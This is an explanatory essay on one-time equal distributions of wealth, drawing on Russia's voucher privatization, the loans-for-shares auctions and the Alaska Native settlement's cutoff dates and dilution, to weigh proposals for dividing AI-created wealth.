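# One-time equal-share distributions of wealth: the historical record and what it implies for AI windfalls

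## What a one-time equal-share distribution is, and why AI has revived the idea

A one-time equal-share distribution divides an asset, or claims on it, equally and only once among everyone on a list fixed at a given date. Russia and Czechoslovakia divided state industry this way in the 1990s, the United States gave Alaska Natives shares in new corporations under a 1971 land settlement, and Mongolia later gave its citizens shares in a coal mine. Some writers on AI now propose dividing the wealth it may create in the same way.

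A hypothetical village of 1,000 people owns a mine worth $10 million, which earns $600,000 a year after costs. The village council turns the mine into a company and divides its ownership into 1,000 units called shares. Each share carries a vote in the company's affairs and a claim on its profits. Each villager gets one share, worth $10,000. If the company pays out all it earns, each share also brings a dividend of $600 a year. A dividend is a regular payment from an asset's income that leaves the asset itself undivided. If the village had owned several companies, the council might have begun with vouchers, which are certificates that citizens can exchange for shares in state companies.

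The council could also have kept the mine and paid every resident an equal yearly dividend. Residents would have no shares to sell, but in the first year they would receive the same amount as they would from shares. If the village grew by ten people the next year, the newcomers would be paid too, and everyone's payment would fall to about $594. Governments that keep an asset in common often put the money into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns may go to services or to citizens. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) notes that Alaska's fund pays citizens, while Norway's pays for public services.

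A basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Taxes usually fund it, so it lasts only as long as the legislature keeps voting for it, and recipients get no asset beyond the payments themselves. A lottery gives the winners property, but only the chances of winning are equal. If the council drew ten names and gave each winner 100 shares, every villager's ticket would be worth $10,000 on average, but 990 people would get nothing.

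### The premise behind the AI proposals

Most households live on wages. The AI proposals start from the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the work that people can do. With AGI, income would come mainly from capital, which includes machines, buildings and everything else productive besides labour. Owners of capital would still have an income, but people who owned none when wages fell could neither earn one nor save up to buy capital later. Trammell and Ho, of the research organization Epoch AI, use the term universal basic capital for the remedy of giving every person income-producing assets rather than cash. A single handover is one way to do this, and endowing each child at birth would be another.

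Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries without this result, so the proposals need a reason why AI would differ. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that capital has so far needed workers to operate it. As the rich accumulate more capital, each extra piece earns less, just as a third hammer is of little use to a carpenter, while the workers needed to operate it all earn more. This has kept capital from taking over the share of income that goes to wages. Robots that can work without people would remove that limit.

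Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) put the argument into a small model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Output is Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is physical capital, including computers and robots, and G combines human thinking (H) with the work of AI software. K and G are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. AI's effect on wages then depends on whether it can replace human thinking entirely.

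- If some essential tasks still need people, the people become the scarce ingredient as AI grows abundant. Labour's share of income settles at a constant level above zero.
- If AI can do every essential task, labour's share tends to zero and the share of physical capital tends to one.

In both cases, the share of income going to AI software also shrinks to nothing in the long run, because software is easy to multiply and something else becomes the bottleneck (people in one case, hardware in the other). This is a concern for any plan to hand out shares in AI companies, because in this model the lasting income goes to whoever owns the chips and robots. However, the model doesn't specify market power, and a software company with a monopoly might keep its profits for much longer.

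About 25% of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, and 42% owned no stocks in 2022, according to Trammell and Patel. The bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of all wealth, according to Federal Reserve governor Barr's July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*.

It is unclear whether or when wages will collapse, so the premise remains conditional. Labour's share of US income was only 52.8% from April to June 2026, the lowest on record, after staying between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). This does not establish the premise, because the decline began in 2001, and the Federal Reserve's Barr listed concentrated industries and weaker bargaining power alongside technology as possible causes (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). *Workers' share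 of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an economist who dates the recent productivity gains to before AI. Barr saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, and in July he said it was impossible to predict whether AI would widen or narrow inequality.

Economists who have forecast AI's effects mostly expect something milder than a world without jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which by 2030 AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots do nearly all industrial work. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025, and attributed only about half of the drop to AI. They also expected the richest tenth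 to hold 80% of the country's wealth by then. The survey therefore lends more support to worries about concentrated ownership than to worries about mass job loss, though its respondents had not seen the AI systems released after February 2026.

### Five decisions

The designers of any such scheme have to decide which assets to divide, who is eligible and as of what date, how claims become ownership, whether people may sell what they receive, and how to judge whether the scheme worked.

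The mine's director may ask for a reward, which would leave less in the village's pool. Insiders, meaning the managers and employees of a company being privatized, usually have the best information about it and the power to obstruct a sale. If the council gives insiders 40% of the company in return for their cooperation, each villager gets $6,000 instead of $10,000. A $4 million debt left on the company's books would reduce each villager's share by the same amount, but less visibly. Russia's voucher programme is relevant here because insiders had claims on the same shares as the public.

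Next the council picks 1 January as the cutoff date, the day on which a person must be alive, resident or enrolled to receive a share. A girl born on 2 January is afterborn, meaning she was born after the cutoff date and so receives no share directly. At 15 births a year, the village will have about 300 afterborn people in twenty years. Some will inherit shares, but in unequal amounts. An only child of two shareholders will end up with two shares, while four siblings whose parents are both shareholders will get half a share each. The council must also decide whether to include a miner who lives over the hill and a villager who left for the city last spring. The Alaska Native settlement shows how a fixed cutoff date affects families over several decades.

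If the village has only a mine to divide, recording ownership takes no more than a thousand entries in a register. Suppose it also has a sawmill and a brewery to divide, and issues vouchers. Few villagers can read company accounts, so most sign their vouchers over to a voucher fund, an investment company that collects citizens' vouchers and bids for shares on their behalf. The shopkeeper who runs the fund put in only one voucher of his own, but he ends up controlling 60% of the mine. He then has the mine sell its ore cheaply to a trading firm that he owns outright. The mine's profit drops from $600,000 to $200,000, and the other $400,000 goes to his firm. He loses a few hundred dollars in dividends on his own voucher. This is tunnelling, the transfer of a company's assets or profits to those who control it, at the expense of its other shareholders. Czechoslovakia and Poland both put investment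 funds between citizens and companies, so their experience is relevant to the decision to use such funds.

If shares can be sold, a villager with a medical bill might sell her $10,000 share for $3,000 in the first winter. The buyer would recover his money in five years if the dividend holds. At that price, he could buy 501 shares, and with them a majority of the votes, for about $1.5 million. The council could prevent this by making shares inalienable, so that holders may not sell, pledge or lease them. Growiec and colleagues argue that universal basic capital needs such a rule because its effect on inequality would otherwise collapse. But the woman with the medical bill would then own a $10,000 share that she could not sell or borrow against to pay it. Russia allowed its citizens to sell their vouchers, while the Alaska Native settlement restricted the sale of shares, so comparing the two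 cases can inform this choice.

Whether the division worked depends on what the council wanted from it. Suppose that ten years later the mine earns 50% more than before, but the shopkeeper owns most of it. The division succeeded if the aim was a productive mine, but not if it was to keep ownership spread across the village. To judge the result, the council needs to have written down its aim beforehand, kept a record of who holds the shares, and found a comparison, such as a similar mine that a neighbouring village never divided. Russia and Czechoslovakia are the cases to consult here, since researchers have had some three decades to follow their companies.

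Alaska's oil fund bears on a choice that comes before all of these, whether to divide the asset at all.

### The case for dividing once, and the case against

A one-time distribution can be set up faster than a permanent fund. The council can fill in a share register within weeks, whereas a fund needs trustees, investment rules and a formula for payments. That speed could matter a good deal if wages fell quickly.

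Supporters also value shares because politicians find them hard to take back. A later council could trim a cash payment with one budget vote, but to recover the mine it would have to expropriate a thousand people, most of whom vote. Trammell and Ho describe the underlying worry that a basic income relies on the state continuing to support citizens after their labour has lost most of its value, when they can no longer strike to demand that support. They also give a fairly strong reply. Rich countries already pay large sums to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour earns little, and have kept doing so. Governments can tax dividends as heavily as they like, so shares are not fully protected either. Ownership can't guarantee against a reversal, but it probably helps by making one slower and more conspicuous.

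Owning shares also gives people individual control. A shareholder votes on how the company is run and collects the dividend wherever the company moves, without going through an official. It is doubtful, though, that a thousand small owners can do much with their votes. Trammell and Ho suggest that a sovereign wealth fund might do better by voting as one large shareholder and by making investments that small savers cannot. Such investments are becoming more common. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

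However, a single handover can't be corrected afterwards. If the council discovers in March that it left forty miners off the list, it has no shares left to give them. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, makes this objection to a plan for dividing resources in space from AI 2040, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. (For life on Earth, the scenario relies on a yearly citizen's dividend, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) recounts.) The essay proposes distributing the pool in portions, called tranches, at different dates, so that each can repair the faults of the one before. The village might divide 500 shares now and 500 in twenty years, among whoever lives there then. That would also reach many people born after the first division, but it gives up some of the speed and leaves half the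 mine within reach of later politicians.

The danger with the best-known precedent is that people sell their shares early. According to the LessWrong essay, ordinary Russians largely sold theirs cheaply, and control passed to a few people within a decade. Full automation would make this danger worse. A villager who sells her share today can still earn wages in the mine and save for another. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy, a family that spent its capital could essentially never recover, and they consider limits on spending as well as on inequality at the top.

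People born after the distribution are in the same position. Young people without an inheritance can now build savings from their wages. Without wages, according to Trammell and Patel, a child's wealth would depend on what the parents own and how much of it they pass on. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts much of this picture, partly because voters might well tax immortal plutocrats. But he suspects that the gap that matters may be between generations. If returns were very high in the first years after the transition, someone alive then who saved half of a modest basic income could be worth millions by the second year, while people born later would start with only their yearly payment. An equal division among the living would not close that gap, and the children of those who sold early would inherit nothing from the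 distribution.

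## Choosing what to hand out: how much of Russian industry reached voucher holders

From 1992 to 1994 the Russian government offered every citizen an identical voucher for shares in state companies. A voucher's value depended largely on how the government settled the claims of insiders and local governments to the same companies.

Russia chose free distribution partly out of necessity. Supyan, writing in the journal Demokratizatsiya, recalls that companies, individuals and even criminal organizations lacked the capital to buy state firms at market prices. Supporters of vouchers also argued that the Russian people had helped create the country's productive assets and so were entitled to a part of them.

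### Who came first

Anatoly Chubais ran the programme from the State Committee on the Management of State Property, in effect the privatization ministry. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who helped to design the programme, describe it in *Privatizing Russia* (1993). The ministry began by sorting the companies. Local governments got most small shops, which they sold mainly for cash. Larger firms in light industry, such as textiles, food processing and furniture, had to privatize. Natural resource and defence firms needed the agreement of the whole government, which in 1993 generally meant that they stayed with the state. In the first year, vouchers therefore gave much easier access to light industry than to natural resources.

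Each firm in the programme became a joint stock company with the state as its only shareholder. Its workforce then voted on how much of it the insiders would take. Lieberman and Nellis (1995), in *Russia*, a World Bank volume, set out the three options:

- Option 1 gave employees 25% of the shares free, but without votes. They could buy another 10%, with votes, at 30% below book value, and top managers could buy 5%.
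- Option 2 let managers and workers together buy 51%, all with votes, at 1.7 times the book value of July 1992.
- Option 3 let managers who contracted to keep the firm competitive and preserve jobs buy 20%, and employees another 20%.

The original plan contained only option 1. Option 2 was a response to groups in parliament that wanted workers to own their firms outright, and choosing it required a two-thirds vote at a general meeting. By March 1994, 74% of about 11,000 firms had chosen option 2, 21% had chosen option 1, and about 1% had chosen option 3.

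According to Boycko and colleagues, workforces usually chose option 2 because they feared that control would otherwise pass to outsiders. It was also very cheap, because the price was 1.7 times an old book value and prices in Russia rose more than tenfold in 1992. Workforces mostly settled for option 1 where the firm had so much equipment that employees couldn't afford half the firm, or where managers got on badly with the workers and did not want them to have votes.

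The state savings bank began distributing the vouchers in October 1992. Every citizen, whatever their age, income or place of residence, could get one for 25 rubles (about five US cents). Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 rubles, and its holder could sell it. By the end of January 1993 Russians had collected about 146 million vouchers. The vouchers were to expire at the end of 1993, but privatization ran late and the government extended them to mid-1994.

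Voucher holders got shares at auctions, which most firms held in their home region. The simplest bid was to hand in a voucher and accept however many shares it bought. If a firm offered 10,000 shares and bidders handed in 5,000 vouchers on these terms, each voucher bought two shares. Bidders could instead name the highest price they would pay, and they got their vouchers back if the final price was higher. The first 18 firms went to auction in December 1992, and nearly 9,500 more, with 10.8 million employees, had followed by the end of February 1994. Lieberman and Nellis estimate that 12,000 to 14,000 firms were privatized in the end, while *Residual Divestiture Following Mass Privatization* counts 16,500 companies whose shares were offered.

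### How much of a typical firm was left

The average firm in the early auctions had about 1,300 employees and capital of 50 million rubles at book value, divided into 50,000 shares of 1,000 rubles each. If it chose option 2, its insiders could buy 25,500 shares at 1,700 rubles each, or about 43 million rubles in all. They had to pay at least half of this in vouchers, which counted at face value. Paying entirely in vouchers would have taken about 4,300 of them, or a little over three per employee, and many employees could have gotten that many from their own families.

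The average firm then sold about 22% of its shares to the public at auction, exchanging 11,000 shares for some 5,300 vouchers. Every citizen had the same voucher, but it bought about two shares for an outsider and almost six for someone who worked at a privatizing company.

About another quarter of the shares stayed with the local property fund, the government office that held and sold the state's stake. Some of these shares were reserved for employees. The fund could sell others to investors who promised to put money into the firm, but Boycko and colleagues report that such sales often amounted to giving shares to managers, their relatives and their friends.

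The rules required firms to sell at least 29% of their shares at voucher auctions. Property funds and managers often got round this by selling small stakes in a series of auctions, and in May 1993 a presidential decree threatened them with disciplinary measures. Lieberman and Nellis say compliance then improved considerably, but their own monthly figures show little sign of improvement. The average stake sold stayed between 18% and 24% from June 1993 to February 1994.

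Even the shares at auction did not all go to outsiders, because managers and workers could bid too. Two small surveys from 1993, by the researchers Joseph Blasi and Katharina Pistor, asked managers who owned their firms once some trading had taken place. Boycko and colleagues report these averages:

| Owner | Blasi's survey | Pistor's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and workers | 70% | 61% |
| State property fund | 16% | 19% |
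| Large outside shareholders | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| Other outside shareholders | about 4.5% | about 8.4% |

Together the surveys covered only 55 firms, and the managers may not have answered accurately. Still, the two agree fairly well. Outsiders of every kind held between a seventh and a fifth of the typical firm. Small outside shareholders, the people one might picture when a government promises to give industry to its citizens, held well under a tenth. (Citizens also held some shares indirectly, since some of the large shareholders were voucher funds.)

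Managers had more control than their own shares gave them. In Blasi's survey they owned 17% of their companies' shares on average, but they often also controlled the workers' votes through informal understandings or formal trusts. Some threatened to dismiss workers who backed a challenger. Others rigged shareholder votes or refused to record share purchases in the company's register.

### What the auctions implied about the value of Russian industry

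Vouchers traded freely, so auction prices in vouchers can be converted to dollars. By June 1993, companies making up about 15% of Russian industry had sold about a fifth of their shares at auction, or 3% of all industrial shares. Buyers had paid about 15 million vouchers, worth less than $10 each, so the 3% cost them at most $150 million. At that rate, all of Russian industry was worth about $5 billion. Boycko and colleagues say other methods give up to $10 billion, still only about the value of one large American company.

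The prices of individual companies were just as odd. The auction valued ZIL, a truck and limousine maker with 103,000 employees and a lot of Moscow real estate, at about $16 million. It valued a central Moscow hotel with 154 employees at more than $8 million, even though the hotel's management had disguised its name, presumably to keep other bidders away. Russian manufacturers were valued at about $100 per employee, compared with $100,000 for manufacturers in the United States.

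Old equipment explains part of this thousandfold gap. Russian manufacturing wages, adjusted for the cost of living, were about a tenth of Western ones, so one might expect Russian firms to be worth a tenth as much per worker, which leaves a factor of 100 unexplained. Boycko and colleagues argue that a shortage of money among buyers does not explain the rest, because some $15 billion had left Russia in 1992 and foreigners were free to bid.

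They attribute this to buyers expecting others to take nearly all the profits. Workers would take them as wages and benefits, and managers by tunnelling, or diverting the firm's assets to themselves. The state would take them through taxes and regulation, or by renationalizing the firm. Judging by the prices, buyers expected these groups together to take about 99% of what belonged to shareholders.

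The economist Robert Shiller, who discussed the paper, found this insufficient because he thought it hard to believe that the average investor gave the average firm almost no chance of earning profits and returning them to investors. Another participant pointed out that buyers had far too little information about the firms, which would also depress prices. The voucher's price more than doubled after President Yeltsin defeated the parliament in October 1993, which is some direct evidence that investors feared the state, but a doubling closes only a small part of a hundredfold gap. The 99% figure is best treated as a guess, though the general point that outsiders were buying a weak claim fits what managers were doing at the time. It also means that the $5 billion measures what small outside shareholders expected to get from Russian industry rather than what the industry was worth.

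### What people did with their vouchers

A citizen with a voucher could sell it, use it to buy shares in their employer, bid with it at an auction, or exchange it for shares in a voucher fund.

Vouchers were easy to sell. The largest Moscow exchange alone handled 60,000 to 100,000 a day in 1993. The number of citizens who sold is harder to estimate, because dealers could trade the same vouchers many times.

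The voucher's market price moved with politics. Its face value was worth roughly $20 at the exchange rate of late 1992, but it traded for less. The price rose in late November, as investors prepared for the first auctions, and collapsed in mid-December, when the reformist acting prime minister, Yegor Gaidar, lost his post. From January to April 1993 it stagnated in rubles and fell quickly in dollars. It doubled to around $10 after voters backed Yeltsin in the referendum of 25 April, and reached 27,000 rubles, or a little over $20, in early November. Even then it was less than half a factory worker's monthly wage. Someone who sold in the spring got perhaps half as much as someone who waited until the autumn, though neither sum would have changed a family's circumstances much.

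By April 1994, according to Lieberman and Nellis, about 80 million vouchers had been used to buy shares, probably 50 to 60 million of them at auction and the rest in workplace purchases. Another 5 to 10 million had gone toward things such as housing and small businesses. Voucher funds had collected about 45 million and invested 27.6 million of them. These figures overlap because the funds spent their vouchers at the auctions, but they imply that individuals or dealers still held some 40 million vouchers only two or three months before they expired.

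By May 1994 there were 624 licensed funds with 21 million shareholders. Many served their shareholders badly, though not always through fraud. Companies paid few dividends, so the funds had almost no income, and some sold their clients' vouchers to cover expenses. In May 1993 the government banned funds from trading in vouchers, but some found ways around the ban. Others bought a company's shares at auction to resell to its managers at a profit, which helped the managers tighten their control.

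The typical fund gave ten of its own shares for each voucher, regardless of how its investments had done since it opened. Newcomers therefore underpaid at existing members' expense if the investments had gained value, and overpaid if they had lost value. Members who wanted their money back could not get it from the fund and had to find a buyer for their shares, for which there was hardly any market.

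Some funds were also dishonest. Lieberman and Nellis describe television advertisements that exaggerated future dividends, many unlicensed funds, and several scandals in which funds defrauded their shareholders. The ministry set up a monitoring unit in Moscow only after millions of people had handed over their vouchers.

Honest funds did not necessarily have much influence either. *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, by Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, surveyed 148 funds that held shares in about 5,000 companies and found that the funds had relatively little effect on how the companies were run, because insiders dominated them. Funds in Czechoslovakia, where insiders received no such privileges, had a much larger role.

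When the vouchers expired, Russia had about 40 million shareholders, counting members of funds. That is little more than a quarter of the number of vouchers, but the other recipients had not necessarily all sold theirs. The funds had collected about two vouchers per shareholder, which suggests that many families put all their vouchers in one name. About 21 million of the shareholders belonged to funds, and the privatized firms employed another 14 million or more people, most of whom could get shares at work. Citizens who owned shares directly in a company where they did not work were therefore probably a small minority.

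### The loans-for-shares auctions were a separate scheme

The businessmen known as oligarchs acquired several of Russia's largest oil and metals companies through a separate process that began more than a year after the vouchers had expired. Critics nonetheless often blame vouchers for the oligarchs' rise.

In late 1995 the government borrowed about $800 million from a few businessmen and companies and pledged blocks of shares in 12 large companies as security. If it did not repay by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. The government did not repay, and the lenders mostly sold the shares to themselves. The state still held these shares after the voucher auctions, so the scheme took none from voucher holders.

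Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, agrees with the critics that the auctions appeared corrupt. The sale of 40% of the oil company Surgutneftegaz took place in a remote Siberian town whose airport happened to close that day, and the winner was the company's own pension fund. But he disputes most of the other charges, partly by comparing what the winners paid with the market value of the shares in October 1995:

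| Company | Stake | Paid ($ million) | Market value ($ million) | Discount | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | 230 | 264 | 13% | Oligarch |
| Sibneft (oil) | 51% | 107 | 128 | 16% | Oligarch |
| Yukos (oil) | 45% | 160 | 291 | 45% | Oligarch |
| Surgutneftegaz (oil) | 40% | 88 | 288 | 69% | Existing managers |
| LUKoil (oil) | 5% | 41 | 383 | 89% | Existing managers |

Governments usually sell shares in state companies at a discount, which other studies put at about 34% on average. By that standard, most of the oligarchs paid a fairly normal price, and the real bargains went to Soviet-era managers. The pledged shares together were worth 8–10% of a very small stock market. Treisman also found that only eight of the 87 Russian billionaires of 2008 had any connection to the scheme. The oil companies that went to oligarchs raised their output by 62% between 1999 and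 2003, compared with 15% for three state-owned ones.

Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000) had supported rapid mass privatization. They write in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* that they came to believe it leads to massive self-dealing where a country lacks the institutions to control it, and that the way Russia sold control of companies made this worse. According to *Auctions Were Loans for Buddies*, published in The Moscow Times at the time of the auctions, only people close to those who ran the state could take part.

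Treisman's evidence on output is fairly persuasive, although it rests on a handful of firms. His argument about price is weaker. Share prices in 1995 were low partly because small shareholders expected those in control to cheat them, which would not worry a buyer about to take control. A large block should therefore have sold for more than the market price. Treisman himself reports that excluded bidders more than once opened their envelopes to show offers tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars higher than the winning bids. The oligarchs took big risks, since the Communists looked likely to win the 1996 election and cancel the deals, but the excluded bidders were willing to take the same risks and pay more.

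The voucher programme did include shares in the most valuable companies. In Treisman's account, however, those companies' managers were often better placed to use it than the public was. Gazprom, the gas monopoly, gave away 58.9% of its shares for vouchers. Those shares were worth about $2.5 billion in late 1995, and at least $1 billion of that went to Gazprom's own management and workers. LUKoil's managers and employees held at least 36% of their company by 1996, and only about a seventh of this came from loans for shares.

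### The reformers' defence

The designers knew they were giving insiders a great deal, but they say no other programme would have passed. In *Voucher Privatization*, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) argue that politics largely dictated even the details of the design.

Managers controlled the firms by 1992. Soviet reforms of the late 1980s had given them power that the ministries used to hold, and they were already diverting profits and assets into businesses of their own. The managers' and workers' lobbies also controlled the parliament. In practice a firm entered the programme only when its insiders filed a privatization plan, so they could stop the process by doing nothing. The reformers offered workers large stakes to gain their support against managers who opposed privatization altogether, and they won over managers by not forcing a large outside owner on them. In the World Bank volume,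 Nellis concludes that little privatization would have happened if Russia had treated insiders like any other buyer.

Speed mattered because the reformers did not expect to stay in power for long. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, who had advised on the programme, wrote that it was important to "make facts" by spreading private property widely before opponents could regroup. They succeeded on this measure. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny's later book, also called *Privatizing Russia*, records that two-thirds of Russian industry was in private hands by 1 July 1994. The reformers' main purpose had always been to separate companies from politicians, who had used the companies to create jobs and win support, rather than to make Russians equally wealthy. They thought almost any private owner would be an improvement.

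Some of the criticism came from allies. Stanley Fischer, who otherwise praised the programme, noted that its designers blamed politics whenever they were uncomfortable with a decision, including option 2. There was presumably more than one way to satisfy the parliament, and the designers had said little about the alternatives. Sachs accepted that the concessions were needed to move quickly, but he objected to calling vouchers the programme's defining feature when the shares given to insiders defined it just as much.

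Others dispute what the speed achieved. Kraakman and colleagues point out that the economic revival they had hoped for did not follow, because managers and controlling shareholders could gain more by stripping companies than by improving them. Fox and Heller, in *Lessons from Fiascos in Russian Corporate Governance*, likewise trace the bad management of Russian companies to the initial structure of privatization. The reformers can answer that managers were also looting companies under state ownership, and Treisman gives examples. But that looting was a reason to change who controlled the companies, and the programme left most of the same managers in charge.

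The defence is convincing on the need to give insiders something, but less convincing on how much they were given and on the lack of protection for everyone else. A parliament full of managers might well have rejected strong rights for outside shareholders too, so it is hard to know how much better a deal the public could have received.

The figures of Boycko and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much reached voucher holders. If buyers at the auctions expected to lose 99% of what was due to them, Russian industry without that loss would have been worth about $500 billion, or some $3,400 for each of the 146 million voucher holders. The government offered only about a fifth of the shares at auction, which reduces this to about $700. Taking off the 99% leaves $7, close to what a voucher sold for in the first half of 1993. The starting value is very uncertain, and Shiller's doubts apply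 to the last step, but it is hard to arrive at a different order of magnitude. Equal vouchers divide only what is left after prior claims, and in Russia those included whatever insiders could take later.

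## Drawing up the list: cutoff dates, births, residence and citizenship

Russia offered its vouchers only once, to citizens of every age, and they expired within two years. Children born too late to receive them never became much of an issue. In Alaska, children born after the cutoff have been an issue for more than fifty years, because the shares that the United States gave to Alaska Natives in the 1970s still pay dividends and carry votes.

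### The Alaska Native roll

Oil companies found oil on Alaska's North Slope in the late 1960s and wanted a pipeline across land that Alaska Natives claimed. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 18 December 1971 extinguished those claims. In return, new corporations owned by Alaska Natives got $962.5 million and 44 million acres. These were twelve regional corporations, more than 200 village corporations, and a thirteenth regional corporation, without land, for Natives who lived outside Alaska (Blair 2016, *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*).

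The U.S. Code's *Enrollment* section required the Secretary of the Interior to list all Natives born on or before 18 December 1971 and living on that day. A Native was a US citizen with at least one-quarter Alaska Indian, Eskimo or Aleut ancestry. People without proof of ancestry could qualify if their village regarded them and a parent as Native. Everyone on the list got 100 shares in a regional corporation, and village residents got another 100 in their village's corporation. After Congress reopened the regional lists, they contained 78,717 people, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

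The Act settled a claim, and the parties to the settlement were the people alive when the president signed it, so the signing date, 18 December, became the cutoff. A baby born the next day got no shares. If someone alive at the signing died while officials were still compiling the roll, that person's heirs got the shares.

The roll assigned people to regions by where they had lived at the April 1970 census, some twenty months before the Act, so nobody could get into a corporation with more oil or timber by moving.

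Even a list tied to a single day was hard to complete. In 1970 about half of Alaska's village communities had no satisfactory telephone or radio link, people spoke more than twenty Native languages, and some of those eligible were fighting in Vietnam. Congress later let people who had missed the deadline enrol. They received shares and part of future payments, but their corporations received no extra land, so the people already on the list were left with a smaller portion of the total.

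Five communities in southeast Alaska, including Haines and Ketchikan, never got the corporations and land that similar communities did. Alaska Native News reports that, in the latest attempt to correct this, the House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2026 (*House Passes H.R. 41, Advancing Recognition for Five Southeast Alaska Native Communities*) and a Senate committee approved its own version in July (*Landless Bill Advances from Senate Committee*).

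### How quickly the afterborn become the majority

Suppose a population stays the same size, births each year equal 1.2% of it, and few children die. One year after the cutoff date, 1.2% of the people will have been born too late to be on the list. After 25 years the share is 25 × 1.2%, or 30%. After 50 years it is a little under 60%, because some of those born after the cutoff will have died. After about a century, nobody on the original list is still alive.

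The afterborn share rises faster in a growing population. If births are a fraction b of the population each year and the population grows at a rate r, the share after t years is roughly (b/r)(1 − e^(−rt)), ignoring deaths among the afterborn. With births of 3% and growth of 2%, that is 59% after 25 years.

Bristol Bay Native Corporation (BBNC), the regional corporation for part of southwest Alaska, had 12,262 shareholders in March 2025 and about 11,000 descendants, according to Senate testimony by Watson (2026). About 60% of the shareholders had inherited their shares or received them as gifts, according to BBNC's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation's Journey to Descendant Enrollment* (2024), which leaves some 4,900 original shareholders. If the 11,000 descendants held no shares, the original shareholders made up about a fifth of shareholders and descendants combined, 53 years after the cutoff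 date. The stable population in the example would still have had more than a third of its original members. Part of the difference is probably that a child with one parent from Bristol Bay and one from elsewhere counts as a full descendant.

### Inheritance, gifts and votes

An afterborn person can get shares in three ways. Inheritance is the oldest, and it splits holdings quickly in large families.

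Shareholders can also give shares away while they are alive, but only to close relatives such as children, grandchildren, nieces and nephews. They can't sell their shares.

Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes the uneven result. Justin Mitchak Gatten, 37, lived on the edge of Utqiagvik with his wife and four children and had inherited 10 shares in the village corporation from his mother. The corporation owned 340 square miles around the town and offered house lots to its original shareholders, so Gatten didn't qualify. He was renting an old quonset hut. Gerad Godfrey, born in 1972, watched three older siblings collect thousands of dollars in dividends from their village corporation before he inherited some of his grandmother's shares.

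The third way is a shareholder vote, allowed by amendments that Congress passed in 1987 and that became law in February 1988. A corporation's shareholders can vote to issue new shares to Natives born after the cutoff date, to people who missed the original enrolment and to those over 65. Congress stated in its findings, printed with the law on govinfo, that each corporation's shareholders must be free to decide whether Natives born after the cutoff should take part. A 1992 amendment let corporations admit descendants with less than one-quarter Native ancestry.

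Arctic Slope Regional Corporation was the first regional corporation to open its list to the afterborn, by 1990, and five others had followed by 2015. Bering Straits and Bristol Bay both voted to do the same in October 2025, bringing the total to eight of the twelve. Only about half a dozen of the more than 150 village corporations had issued shares to the afterborn by late 2021, partly because the process requires lawyers, actuaries and shareholder surveys. The process took Kuukpik, a village corporation on the North Slope, six years.

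The law caps new shares at 100 per person. It also allows a corporation to cancel them when the holder dies, limit their votes or forbid their holders to give them away, as the U.S. Code sets out. Corporations have used this freedom in quite different ways:

| Corporation | Approved | New shares for each descendant |
|---|---|---|
| NANA | 1992 | 100 for descendants of village shareholders, 50 for descendants of those enrolled outside a village |
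| Doyon | 1992 | 30 in childhood, 70 more at 18 |
| Sealaska | 2007 | 100 from the age of 18, for life |
| Ahtna | 2008 | 30 in childhood, 70 more at 18 with a high school diploma or at 21 without one |
| Calista | 2015 | 100, with votes from the age of 18 |
| Bering Straits | 2025 | 50 at any age, for life |
| Bristol Bay | 2025 | 20, with dividends only if the board declares them |

Opening the list has also produced new exclusions. In June 2022, Sealaska's shareholders voted by 57% to 40% to drop the one-quarter ancestry rule for descendants, which made about 15,000 more people eligible, according to the Juneau Empire's *Sealaska Corp drops blood quantum requirement*. But the law lets corporations waive that rule only for people born after the cutoff date, so a woman with one-eighth Native ancestry who was born in 1972 can now join but her brother born in 1970 can't. Sealaska promised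 in its *Update About Ineligible Descendants* (2022) to take up the case of people in the brother's position.

### The argument over dilution

New shares bring no new assets, so each existing share becomes a claim on a smaller part of the company. The objection that issuing free stock would dilute what existing shareholders owned appears in a Reagan Library document from about 1987, written before the amendments became law.

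Calista, whose region is the delta of the Yukon and Kuskokwim rivers, shows how much adding shareholders can reduce each payment, because it gave newcomers the same 100 shares as everyone else. In one year the number of shareholders rose from 13,000 to 28,000, while the total winter dividend rose only from $2.4 million to $2.6 million, according to KYUK's *Winter Dividends From Calista* (2018). Someone with 100 shares had received $175 the year before, and the new payment works out to roughly $93.

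By early 2025 Calista had 4,154,000 shares, up from 1,330,000 in 1972, according to Calista (2025). An original shareholder's part of each payout had therefore fallen by about two-thirds. Calista paid out about $75 million in all the years before 2020 and has paid $85 million since. Yearly payments per share still rose, from a little over $1 to roughly $4, without adjusting for inflation. Business growth has more than made up for dilution, but without the new shares the recent payments per share would have been about three times as large.

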